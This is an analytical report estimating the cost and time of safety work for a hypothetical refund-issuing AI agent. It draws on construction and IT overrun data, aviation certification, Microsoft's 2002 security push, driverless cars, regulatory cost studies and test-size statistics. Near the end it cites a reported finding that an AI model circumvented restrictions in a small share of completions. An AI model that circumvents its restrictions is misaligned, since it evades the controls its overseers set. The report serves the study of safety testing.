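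It is unclear how much data this result is based on. Oxford Global Projects reports a sample of 56 construction projects, but Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, describe data from only one. The researchers may have used the 56 projects to form the reference classes and then forecast a single project. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about other projects.

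Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results, many of them from small samples. Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran one of the larger tests, using data on 420 public buildings in Turkey. Uplifts calculated from three-quarters of the buildings improved the forecasts for the rest. The method did best before the design stage, and regression did better afterwards. Nobody had tested the British uplifts on projects outside the sample when De Reyck and colleagues recommended doing so. They could not run the test themselves because the data were confidential.

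The review also includes less favourable results. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent reason for Iceland's road authority to adopt the method, because the authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better. An uplift makes every project look more expensive, including the good ones, so a more accurate average cost does not guarantee better decisions.

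### Objections and replies

Two honest forecasters can choose different classes and arrive at different budgets. For a British railway, one could use the 18 British projects in the data and the other all 355. The British projects give uplifts of 12% at the P50 and 68% at the P80, while the full set gives 19% and 60%. Oxford Global Projects try to settle such choices with statistical tests. They recommend the full set for rail because they found no significant difference between British and foreign projects, and because they consider any class of fewer than 20 too small. For roads they had 202 British projects, and several tests showed a difference from the rest of the world. The department's road uplifts match the British figures.

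These tests are a limited safeguard because, as De Reyck and colleagues point out, a small sample can hide a real difference. Twenty projects is also a low minimum. The P80 of a class that size is roughly its 16th-lowest ratio, which will fall between the true P60 and the true P90 about nine times in ten. In a class with a long tail, those two can be very far apart. Old data can also mislead. Britain used to add 200% to IT projects at the first stage and now adds 69%, and De Reyck and colleagues wonder whether the old figure was ever right. A forecaster can at least write down the criteria for the class before seeing what uplift it gives.

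Estimators who expect an uplift can also lower their figures to cancel it out. If they know the department will add 60%, they can submit £62.5 million for a project they expect to cost £100 million, and the uplift brings the budget back to £100 million. The method's two best-known advocates disagreed about how much this matters. According to Park, Flyvbjerg expected little from the method where politics is the main cause of low estimates, while Kahneman thought it would work there too, as long as an independent body checked the figures.

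Park's results partly support Kahneman, because British overruns should not have fallen if estimators had cancelled out the whole uplift. Lowering estimates to offset the uplift also becomes harder to repeat, because a project with an artificially low estimate ends with a high overrun ratio, which raises the next uplift once the project joins the reference class. But estimators could respond by cutting their figures further, so Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that a separate team apply the uplift and that organisations reward accurate forecasts.

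Managers may also spend a generous budget simply because they have it. The usual safeguard is to hold the extra money in a reserve that the project manager doesn't control and release it only when a real problem comes up. Nobody knows how well this works, because researchers have rarely tracked the extra money after approval. The overrun ratio can't reveal the waste, since a project that squanders its reserve still finishes on budget. Cantarelli and colleagues also suspect that sponsors who balk at a large uplift will settle for 20% or 30%, which may be too little to cover a serious overrun but enough to encourage extra features.

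Love and other critics of the bias explanation object that a list of ratios doesn't show why projects overran. A forecaster doesn't need to know the causes, just as a life insurer can price a policy without knowing what each customer will die of. But this works only while the causes stay much the same, and a manager who wants to prevent an overrun still has to know what might cause it. The Department for Transport therefore also requires teams on large projects to assess each project's own risks one by one. The two methods are hard to combine. If a team deals with a known risk in advance, the project's uplift should presumably go down, but Cantarelli and colleagues found no statistical basis for deciding by how much.

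Fat tails can make an average uplift unreliable, but a P80 stays stable, as it did in the IT data. Oxford Global Projects also report means, but only for projects between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This trimming makes the mean stable by leaving out the projects that account for most of the total overrun. Their mean overrun for IT is 42% at the last stage, about half the 80% in the 2022 data, which probably contain many of the same projects.

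A P80 budget doesn't show how far the other 20% of projects could overrun. A company that could not survive a tenfold overrun therefore also needs a rule for when to stop, and Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that researchers study such rules. Flyvbjerg concedes that reference class forecasting can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

### The Danish Signalling Programme

In January 2009 the Danish parliament gave Rail Net Denmark, the country's railway infrastructure manager, 23.6 billion kroner to replace all its signalling systems. Rail Net Denmark had set the budget with reference class forecasting. The work went to plan at first, but in November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the project was proving harder than expected. The chief executive, the finance chief and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new managers said they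 would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the programme over several years and concluded that the method had not produced an accurate estimate. Themsen argues that no technique can remove bias from an estimate, because the people who produce it always have interests of their own, and the tools and documents they use also shape the result. Choosing a reference class and a level of risk is part of that process.

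One failed project is weak evidence against a probabilistic method, because one in five projects should exceed a P80 budget even if the forecast is perfect. The case is more useful for showing why forecasters should measure more than cost. The managers expected to use up the reserve, so someone who looked only at the money might have thought the forecast was nearly right. The failure was clearer in the schedule and in what the programme would deliver. An organisation that corrects only its cost estimate can stay within budget by finishing late or doing less, which for safety work could mean launching an agent after fewer tests.

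### When no comparable project exists

*The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, describes how a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants in 2004, because the government wanted the industry to pay into a fund for the work. The official asked Flyvbjerg, who had no data on decommissioning and didn't think he could help. But the official had read his work on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways, and proposed using the cost overruns on those projects as a floor, on the assumption that decommissioning would be at least as risky. The industry could start paying on that basis, and the government could raise the payments as it learned more.

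Nobody could check the assumption at the time, but it was reasonable because builders had far more experience with roads than anyone had with dismantling reactors. A floor also sets no upper limit, so it cannot provide a P80. A floor suited the Swedish fund because the payments would run for decades and the government could correct them along the way.

Enough plants have since closed for researchers to try reference class forecasting on decommissioning. Lordan-Perret and colleagues studied nine American plants, and Cantarelli and colleagues report that the results were mixed. Conventional estimates could do better at moderate levels of confidence, while reference class forecasting tended to do better at high ones.

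Planners of fusion power plants face the same difficulty, because nobody has built one yet. Brown, Lux and Cowan propose using a reference class of other projects that were about as new and complex. The Department for Transport similarly advises creating a custom reference class for unusual projects, and it allows a larger uplift than the standard one for novel work.

Another option is to split the project into parts that other people have done before. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a bank whose teams thought their IT projects were unique until they broke them down into tasks, such as setting up a test environment, and colleagues could say how long they had waited for those. But the forecasts for the parts do not simply add up to a forecast for the whole project. If the parts are independent, the sum of their P80s is usually more than the project needs for an 80% chance of staying within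 the estimate, and if they have long tails, the sum of their P50s is usually too low for a 50% chance. Problems that spread from one part to another also add costs that would not appear in any single part's record.

A company that deploys an AI agent could use the record of ordinary IT projects to set a minimum safety budget. Like the Swedish government, it would need to plan from the start to revise the figure, for instance after the first round of testing.

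## What did safety work cost in fields that resemble this one?

We can use ordinary IT projects to set only a minimum for an agent's safety budget, because most IT teams never have to prove that their system is safe. Teams that write aircraft software and companies that run driverless cars do have to prove it. Microsoft once halted work on Windows to look for security flaws, and regulators have estimated in advance what many safety and environmental rules would cost. Engineers in these fields usually underestimated the cost or time the work would take, while regulators more often overestimated the cost.

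### Safety-critical and secure software

Safety work can be very expensive without going over budget. If it doubles the cost of a system and managers budgeted for that, the overrun ratio is 1.0. Cost models estimate how much more safety-critical software costs than ordinary software, which helps managers set the budget, but they don't show how often teams exceed it.

One widely used model, COCOMO II, estimates the effort a project needs in person-months. The manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) bases the estimate on the size of the program and 17 multipliers:

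effort = A × size^E × M1 × M2 × … × M17

A is a constant fitted to past projects, and E depends on features such as how well the team works together. Each M describes one aspect of the project, and an ordinary rating is 1.00, which leaves the estimate unchanged. The multiplier for required reliability depends on what a failure would do:

| Effect of a failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 |
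| Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 |
| Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 |
| High financial loss | 1.10 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 |

The refund company budgeted $1 million of safety work for a $4 million build, or 25%. That is more than the 10% that COCOMO II adds for high financial loss, but the 10% excludes the testing that any ordinary program gets, and a critical system usually has high ratings on other factors too. Software that endangers life has a multiplier of 1.26, and it will probably also need a very large test database (1.28) and far more documentation than usual (1.23). Together the three multipliers nearly double the effort (1.26 × 1.28 × 1.23 ≈ 1.98).

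Another multiplier covers changes in the platform, the hardware and software that a program relies on. A major change every six months is ordinary, while one every two months adds 15% to the cost. An agent depends on its model much as a program depends on its operating system, so a supplier who often replaces the model would presumably raise the cost in a similar way. However, nobody had language models in mind when they fitted these numbers.

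COCOMO II's reliability rating also doesn't account for attackers. Venson (2019) collected earlier attempts to add security to cost models, whose estimates vary widely. One adds at most 5% to the size of the project. A model for weapon systems multiplies effort by 1.87 when security requirements are high, and a model for secure operating systems multiplies it by up to 3.75. COSECMO adds between 20% and 80% at its first level above the ordinary and between 781% and 3,125% at its highest.

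The COSECMO figures are probably a rule of thumb. Each range is 2.5 times the one before it, and the top of each range is four times the bottom. Real projects are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Venson lists the figures as unvalidated expert estimates. The weapon-systems figure has better support, from 73 data points as well as expert opinion.

Boehm and Venson (2020), in *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs*, asked security specialists for new estimates using a Delphi survey, in which experts give figures, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Seventeen people took part in the first round and 14 in the second. Moving from the lowest level of security to the highest multiplies effort by 3.7 based on the median answers, or by 10.3 based on the averages, which are higher because a few people gave very high figures. Participants also expected security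 features to make the program larger, by a median of about two-thirds, which would raise the 3.7 to roughly six.

The specialists, who had an average of eleven years' experience, disagreed most about testing and review. On average, they estimated that the highest level of security would multiply this part of the work by 2.6, but the standard deviation was 2.3. With this much disagreement among experienced specialists, the refund company's managers can't expect a reliable figure for testing from one or two experts.

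Aviation has a longer history of proving that software is safe. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and most of them concern verification. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, Hilderman (2014) estimates that the previous version of the standard added 20–40% to costs. Hilderman works for a firm that sells certification services, and a low estimate helps the firm sell them. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, some of whom work for Airbus Helicopters, give a much higher figure for the NH90 helicopter. They attribute most of the cost of developing its avionics software to qualification, the legally binding approval process. If so, qualification added more than 100% to the cost of the rest of the development.

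Both figures can be right. A company that already tests and documents its software carefully pays only a little more to meet the standard, but the total cost of qualification also includes work the company would have done anyway. The refund company has the same problem when it decides whether a cap on refunds belongs in the build budget or the safety budget.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) calls the cost of highly dependable software "often exorbitant" and finds that certification has a mixed record, with some schemes largely ineffective. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, before two of them crashed. This doesn't show that the cost was unexpected. *Safety certification of airborne software* (Dodd and Habli, 2012) comes closer, describing the outcome of certification audits as unpredictable. A team that fails an audit has to do more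 work, which it probably didn't budget for.

Air traffic control provides better evidence of overruns. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), a network of ground stations and satellites that checks and corrects GPS signals for pilots. In 1994 the FAA expected to spend $508 million and start using the system by 1997, according to *National Airspace System* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2004) reports that WAAS entered service six years late and that its development cost rose by $1.5 billion. Measured from the 1994 plan, the overrun ratio is about 4.0 for cost and 3.0 for time (nine years instead of three).

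Proving that WAAS was safe caused much of the trouble. The FAA required that the system fail to warn pilots of dangerously misleading information no more than once in 10 million approaches. GAO expected the FAA to need at least three more years and another $200–240 million to show that WAAS met this requirement, according to Nextgov's *GAO hits satellite navigation plan* (2000). The article also quotes GAO's view that the FAA's managers and the product team had "underestimated the complexity" of the problem.

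Even so, $240 million is only about a sixth of the final increase. GAO's estimate may have been too low as well, but the FAA also had an overambitious schedule, software problems, and two offices that coordinated poorly because their priorities competed. So not all of the overrun should count as safety cost. The FAA had approved WAAS partly because it expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and GAO thought the trouble with the warning requirement also made that less certain.

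On another system, the FAA tried to save time on safety evaluations and lost far more time later. In 1995 it accelerated the schedule for new air traffic controller workstations, leaving little time to study how controllers would use them. The FAA therefore didn't involve controllers or maintenance technicians in those evaluations. The controllers and technicians later objected to inconsistent warning alarms and colour codes, among other things. The FAA had to restructure the contract, and the project ended up three years late and $500 million over budget.

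GAO chose these systems because they were among the most expensive, and people remember the worst projects best. A later audit of 30 major FAA programmes found that 11 (about 37%) were over budget, by a total of $4.2 billion, and 15 were late, by between two months and more than 14 years (Spence 2012, *General Aviation News*). The share over budget is close to the 41% of IT projects in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. As with IT, most programmes had no cost overrun and a minority had very large ones. WAAS had the 14-year delay because the audit measured up to when the whole programme was complete, rather than when pilots could first use it.

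As with these systems, an AI agent's developers have to show that a harm is rare, and neither they nor their managers know how much work that will take. But the refund company can't copy the aviation engineers' method of reading every line of a program and tracing it to a written requirement, because nobody can do this with a language model. That would make its task harder, though it can also tolerate much more frequent errors than one in 10 million, at least for small refunds.

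### Microsoft's security push

In early 2002 Microsoft paused Windows development so that its engineers could look for security flaws. It reported both how long it had planned for the work to take and how long it actually took, which companies seldom do for safety work alone.

Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* reported in February 2002 that Microsoft's coding halt would last a month, with security training for the engineers and a review of the existing code. In a July e-mail to customers, Bill Gates wrote that Microsoft had expected the halt to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million (Reuters, quoted in a security mailing-list post by Klein, 2002). Six months later, Microsoft vice president Mike Nash gave higher figures of 10 weeks and $200 million, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* (2003). By Nash's account,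 the halt took about 2.3 times as long as planned.

Gates didn't give a planned cost. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that most of the money went on the pause in writing code, so the cost probably rose roughly in line with the time. Nash's figures also seem more realistic. If all 8,500 engineers stopped for two months, $100 million comes to about $70,000 a year for each of them, which is low for a Microsoft engineer's salary, benefits and office space. At $200 million over 10 weeks, it is a little over $120,000 a year.

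Microsoft had recently done something similar on a smaller scale. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner says that in late 2001 a team of one to two thousand people stopped all other work on the .NET runtime, a component that runs other programs, and worked only on security until they were comfortable with the rate of vulnerabilities. Unlike that team, which let its date move, the Windows team announced a date and then missed it, presumably because it wasn't willing to lower its security standard. A company that sets both a standard and a date in advance is likely to miss one of them.

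Microsoft continued the work after the halt with similar reviews of Office and its programming tools. In the first half of 2002 it issued security bulletins at about the same rate as the year before, although many probably concerned products it had already shipped. In January 2003 it announced a flaw that could affect its three most recent Windows servers.

Klein blamed the cost on late planning, and cited a professor's rule that a problem which costs $1 to fix in planning costs $10 during development and $100 after release. Klein had no data to support those numbers, but the Windows halt illustrates why late safety work is expensive, since thousands of engineers had to stop what they were doing. The refund company's team is much smaller, but it could also face a long delay if it discovers shortly before launch that attackers can control the agent.

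This is probably the closest match to the safety work on an agent before launch, because a commercial company had nearly finished its software, expected people to attack it and had to decide when it was secure enough. But it is a single, famous case, so it can't provide a P80 or show what usually happens.

### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car Google had built without a steering wheel or pedals. Many in the industry expected a commercial service to follow within a few years. Earlier that year Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, had said in a TED talk that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure the boy wouldn't need one.

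Carmakers and ride-hailing companies made similar promises:

- In December 2015 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have full autonomy in about two years.
- In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching one.
- In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.
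- In November 2017 General Motors told investors that it would launch a large robotaxi service in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless rides for the public in 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended its permit. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about five and a half years after Urmson's talk. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, more than nine years after the talk. Urmson had described a goal rather than a formal estimate, but with that goal as the baseline, the overrun ratio is about 1.2 for Phoenix and 2.1 for San Francisco. The technology was safe enough for quiet suburban streets years before Waymo opened it to everyone in a dense city, so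 the length of the delay depends on the use.

The forecasts were further off about scale. In March 2018 Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. In November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

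Safety work continues even with that record. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

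The gap between the demonstration and the service was long mainly because a demonstration has to succeed only a few times, on a route the developers can choose, while a service has to succeed nearly every time. Even if 99.9% of Waymo's rides went well, about 500 a week would go wrong.

Rare problems also take much longer to find than common ones. Suppose a test fleet of self-driving cars covers 10,000 miles a day (an invented figure). A problem that occurs once in 1,000 miles will come up about ten times a day, so engineers can study it and check their fix within a week. A problem that occurs once in 10 million miles will come up about once every three years. Engineers can simulate rare situations, but they first have to think of them. Progress is therefore fast while the team is fixing common problems and slows down later, even if the engineers work just as hard. Someone who extrapolates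 from the early progress will predict a date that is far too early. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers then takes many more miles.

A new city or type of road can bring problems that self-driving cars haven't encountered before. Waymo's long record on city streets couldn't show how its cars would behave at a freeway closure. Similarly, a year of safely issuing refunds wouldn't show the refund company how its agent would behave if allowed to close accounts.

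Agents resemble driverless cars more closely than they resemble most other software. Both act among people who behave unexpectedly, and both can do well in a demonstration long before they are safe. But a software agent is much easier to confine. It can wait an hour for a person to approve a large refund, which a car at a busy junction can't do. Developers can also test many copies of an agent in a simulated payment system at little cost, without endangering pedestrians. The driverless-car record therefore probably overstates the cost and time needed to make a narrow agent with strict limits safe. It is more relevant to a company that wants to remove human approvals, because the agent then has to handle rare cases by itself.

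### Regulations that cost less than expected

Regulatory cost estimates, by contrast, tend to be too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared what regulators expected 28 rules to cost with later studies of the actual costs. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

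An earlier version of the study with 25 rules, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), explains the method in more detail. They consulted more than 50 experts to find rules that had both an official estimate and a detailed later study. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or within its stated range. The results for the 25 rules depend on what one counts:

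| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or risk removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution or risk removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The EPA and OSHA were about as likely to underestimate the cost per unit as to overestimate it. They overestimated total costs largely because the rules removed less pollution or risk than they had expected, sometimes because there was less to remove and sometimes because firms didn't fully comply. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA had predicted on its 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many of them didn't meet it. Harrington and colleagues counted this as an overestimate of the cost, but point out that the benefits were smaller too.

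Later research also suggests that rules often achieve less than regulators expect. Resources for the Future, the think tank behind the first study, then reviewed more rules and found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 by at least 25% and underestimated those of 6, according to the Cato Institute's *presume much*.

Some of the savings were real, and many came from new technology. Regulators usually have to show that firms can comply with a rule, so they base their estimates on existing methods. When the EPA first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially. Within about five years, it was in most new American car air conditioners. Industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Firms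 could trade those permits, so they profited from finding cheaper methods. Regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules in the study that relied on such incentives.

Sometimes a safety rule could be met much more simply than forecast. Officials estimated that a limit on one pesticide residue would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

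Harrington and colleagues give three further reasons, which are more procedural. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before adopting it and don't recalculate the cost. Some estimates are meant as a maximum rather than an average. And estimates that are too low are more likely to be corrected, because an industry will complain about them but has little reason to object to estimates that are too high.

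The sample has weaknesses. Economists like to study rules with financial incentives, so these make up about a third of the sample, though they are only a tiny share of all regulation. The researchers were studying environmental and workplace rules, so they also left out an American rule that required an extra brake light on cars and cost about twice the official estimate. Overestimates may also have become less common. All five federal rules from before 1981 cost less in total than the agencies had expected, compared with five of the eleven later ones that the researchers could classify.

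### Why engineers guess low and regulators guess high

Incentives explain part of the difference. Managers seeking approval for a project benefit from low estimates, while companies trying to stop a regulation benefit from high ones. Regulators get much of their data from the companies they regulate, so some of that bias can end up in official figures. The agencies' own interests don't explain the overestimates. Harrington and colleagues found no systematic underestimation at the EPA or OSHA, although some critics had expected agencies to understate costs so that they could pass more rules.

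The two groups also estimate different things. An engineer estimates the cost of making one system work, often assuming that little will go wrong. A regulator adds up the costs for hundreds of firms, often using high but plausible estimates, and assumes that they will all comply using today's technology. Surprises usually make the engineer's project more expensive, but the regulator's total can fall when firms find a cheaper method or ignore the rule.

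Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that new technology doesn't produce similar savings in public construction projects. The reason may be that a project team normally chooses its design early and builds it once, so it can't benefit much from a better method invented three years later. A regulation applies for decades to many firms, and once one finds a cheaper way to comply, the rest can copy it. The first firm to comply may therefore overrun its budget even if the industry spends less than the regulator expected.

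The refund company could give different figures for the cost of the same safety work. Its managers have a reason to give the board a low one, and its lobbyists have a reason to give the government a high one if the government proposes to make the work compulsory. A reader of either figure should ask who produced it and what decision they wanted to influence.

### What these records would predict for an agent

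The table applies the overrun ratios from the other fields to the refund company's hypothetical estimate of $1 million and six months. Most of the ratios are each based on a single project, so the results are illustrations, not percentiles.

| Comparison | Actual result relative to plan | Refund company's result at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WAAS | about 4.0 for cost, 3.0 for time | $4 million, 18 months |
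| Windows security push | just under 2.0 to 2.3 for time | 12 to 14 months |
| Waymo, from Urmson's 2015 goal | 1.2 to 2.1 for time | 7 to 12 months |
| Ford's 2021 robotaxi | never launched | no launch |
| Regulations | total cost too high for 14 of 28 rules, too low for 3 | probably $1 million or less |

The regulatory record is the least suitable for this estimate, even though it has the largest sample in the table. The company is estimating its own first project, as an engineer would, and can't wait for other companies to find cheaper methods. The record is more useful for the years after launch, because if many companies have to test agents, they will probably develop shared tools and the price of each test should fall. A government estimating what a safety rule for agents would cost the whole industry over ten years should therefore give the regulatory record more weight than the Windows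 one.

Cheaper tests may not lower the total cost, though. The EPA and OSHA estimated the cost per unit fairly well but were worse at estimating the number of units. The refund company has the same difficulty estimating how many rounds of testing it will need.

The Windows push is the most reasonable comparison for the work before launch, and it suggests planning for about twice the expected time. WAAS is a better warning for an agent that could do serious harm and so needs proof of a very low failure rate. A bigger budget won't help if the agent, like Ford's robotaxi, is never ready to launch, so the company also needs a rule for when to stop.

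## How much testing does it take to show that an agent is safe?

A company that wants to show that its agent does harm in fewer than one task in 10,000 needs about 30,000 test tasks with no harm in any of them. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tasks. Managers can calculate these numbers before testing starts, so budgets should include them. But the numbers are minimums, because an agent that is safe enough will often fail such a test, and the calculation rests on assumptions that don't hold well for agents.

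### The rule of three

Suppose an agent does harm in a share p of its tasks, and a tester runs n tasks that don't affect one another. The chance that all n go well is

(1 − p)^n

Testers usually ask for 95% confidence, which means rejecting every value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0, and for a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The highest rate of harm that is still consistent with a clean test is therefore

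p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the hypothetical refund company tolerates one undeserved refund in 1,000 tasks, it needs 3,000 clean trials. It would want a stricter limit on sending a customer's card details to a stranger. A limit of one leak in 10,000 tasks requires 30,000 clean trials, but if the agent answers 1,000 e-mails a day, that still allows a leak every ten days. A limit of one in a million would allow a leak about every three years and require 3 million clean trials.

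Researchers often test agents on far fewer tasks. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) ran two agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, once on each of 100 tasks. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points, so either could be the better agent. The tasks measured ability, but a safety test of the same size that found no harmful actions would show only that the agent does harm in fewer than 3% of tasks.

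A clean record is also a weaker guide to the future than it looks. If a manager starts by treating every value of the rate p as equally likely, then after n clean tasks the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about one in two. The refund company handles 30,000 tasks a month, so under this assumption a clean month would be followed by another only about half the time.

### Why a safe agent can fail

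Suppose the refund agent leaks card details once in 20,000 tasks, which is half the rate the company will tolerate. In 30,000 trials it will leak 1.5 times on average, and the chance of no leaks is only 22%. If the test allows no leaks, the agent will fail nearly four times out of five even though it meets the company's standard.

To have an 80% chance of passing, the agent needs a true failure rate p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.8, so p is about 0.223 / n. The limit the company wants to claim is 3.0 / n, so the true rate has to be about 13 times lower. An agent that has to show fewer than one leak in 10,000 therefore needs a true rate of about one in 134,000.

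A planner who budgets for an agent that just meets the limit will probably miss this. The test itself may be cheap, but making the agent 13 times safer could take a lot of engineering. The company can reduce that margin by running a longer test that allows a few leaks:

| Leaks allowed | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 | True rate that gives an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 134,000 |
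| 1 | 47,400 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1 in 21,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If they plan for no leaks, see one and then extend the test to 47,400, the 95% confidence no longer holds, because the agent has had a second chance to pass.

The same problem arises when a team fixes a leak and restarts the test. If the agent leaks once in 20,000 tasks and the fixes make no difference, the team will need about 70,000 trials on average to get 30,000 clean ones in a row, which is 2.3 times as many as planned. Repeated attempts can also let a bad agent pass. An agent that leaks exactly once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A team that reports a clean final attempt should therefore also report the attempts that failed.

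### Cars and flight software

Some harms are so rare that nobody can test for them before launch. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour.

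It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than human drivers. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. For a 5% improvement, it would need to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. A developer can drive that far in two months. Waymo drove nearly all of its 270 million driverless miles after opening its service.

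NASA engineers had reached a similar conclusion about flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years.

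Extrapolating from the bugs engineers have already fixed may not make testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

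The refund company is in a better position. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets their standard. An agent that answers e-mail is closer to this than to an autopilot, because the company can run hundreds of copies against a simulated payment system. The company's target is also far more lenient. Testing for a rate of one leak in 10,000 is therefore feasible, but the company still needs to estimate the cost.

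### What the trials cost

The cost of testing an agent depends partly on the software around the model. On a subset of their tasks, Salman and colleagues found that OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot and used 19 times as much peak memory. A company that chooses the heavier system needs the extra time and memory for every trial.

Somebody also has to decide whether each trial went well, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than running the program. Suppose a trial costs the refund company $0.60 in computing, and an employee on $40 an hour spends three minutes checking it, which adds $2 (both prices invented). The bill at various sizes would be:

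- $78,000 for 30,000 trials, a small part of the $1 million safety budget
- $442,000 for the 170,000 trials that allow ten leaks
- $7.8 million for the 3 million trials that a limit of one in a million requires

The company could use a second model to check the results, which would be cheaper but miss some leaks. If the checker catches 80% of them, the limit that a clean test supports rises from 3 / n to 3 / (0.8 × n), and the company needs 37,500 trials instead of 30,000. The company also has to measure the share of leaks the checker catches, for example by hiding known leaks among the results.

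A planner should also check what counts as one trial in a published rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is below one in 10,000, the refund company's limit, but a completion is a single output from the model. If the agent needs 20 completions to handle one e-mail, the same rate could mean a violation in as many as one task in 500.

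### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose the tester writes 300 customer e-mails and runs the agent on each one 100 times. If a leak depends almost entirely on what the e-mail asks for, those 30,000 runs count as only about 300 independent trials, and the tester can claim only that fewer than one e-mail in 100 causes a leak. Repeated runs are still useful because agents vary from run to run, but getting more independent trials means writing new cases, which is slower and more expensive than rerunning old ones.

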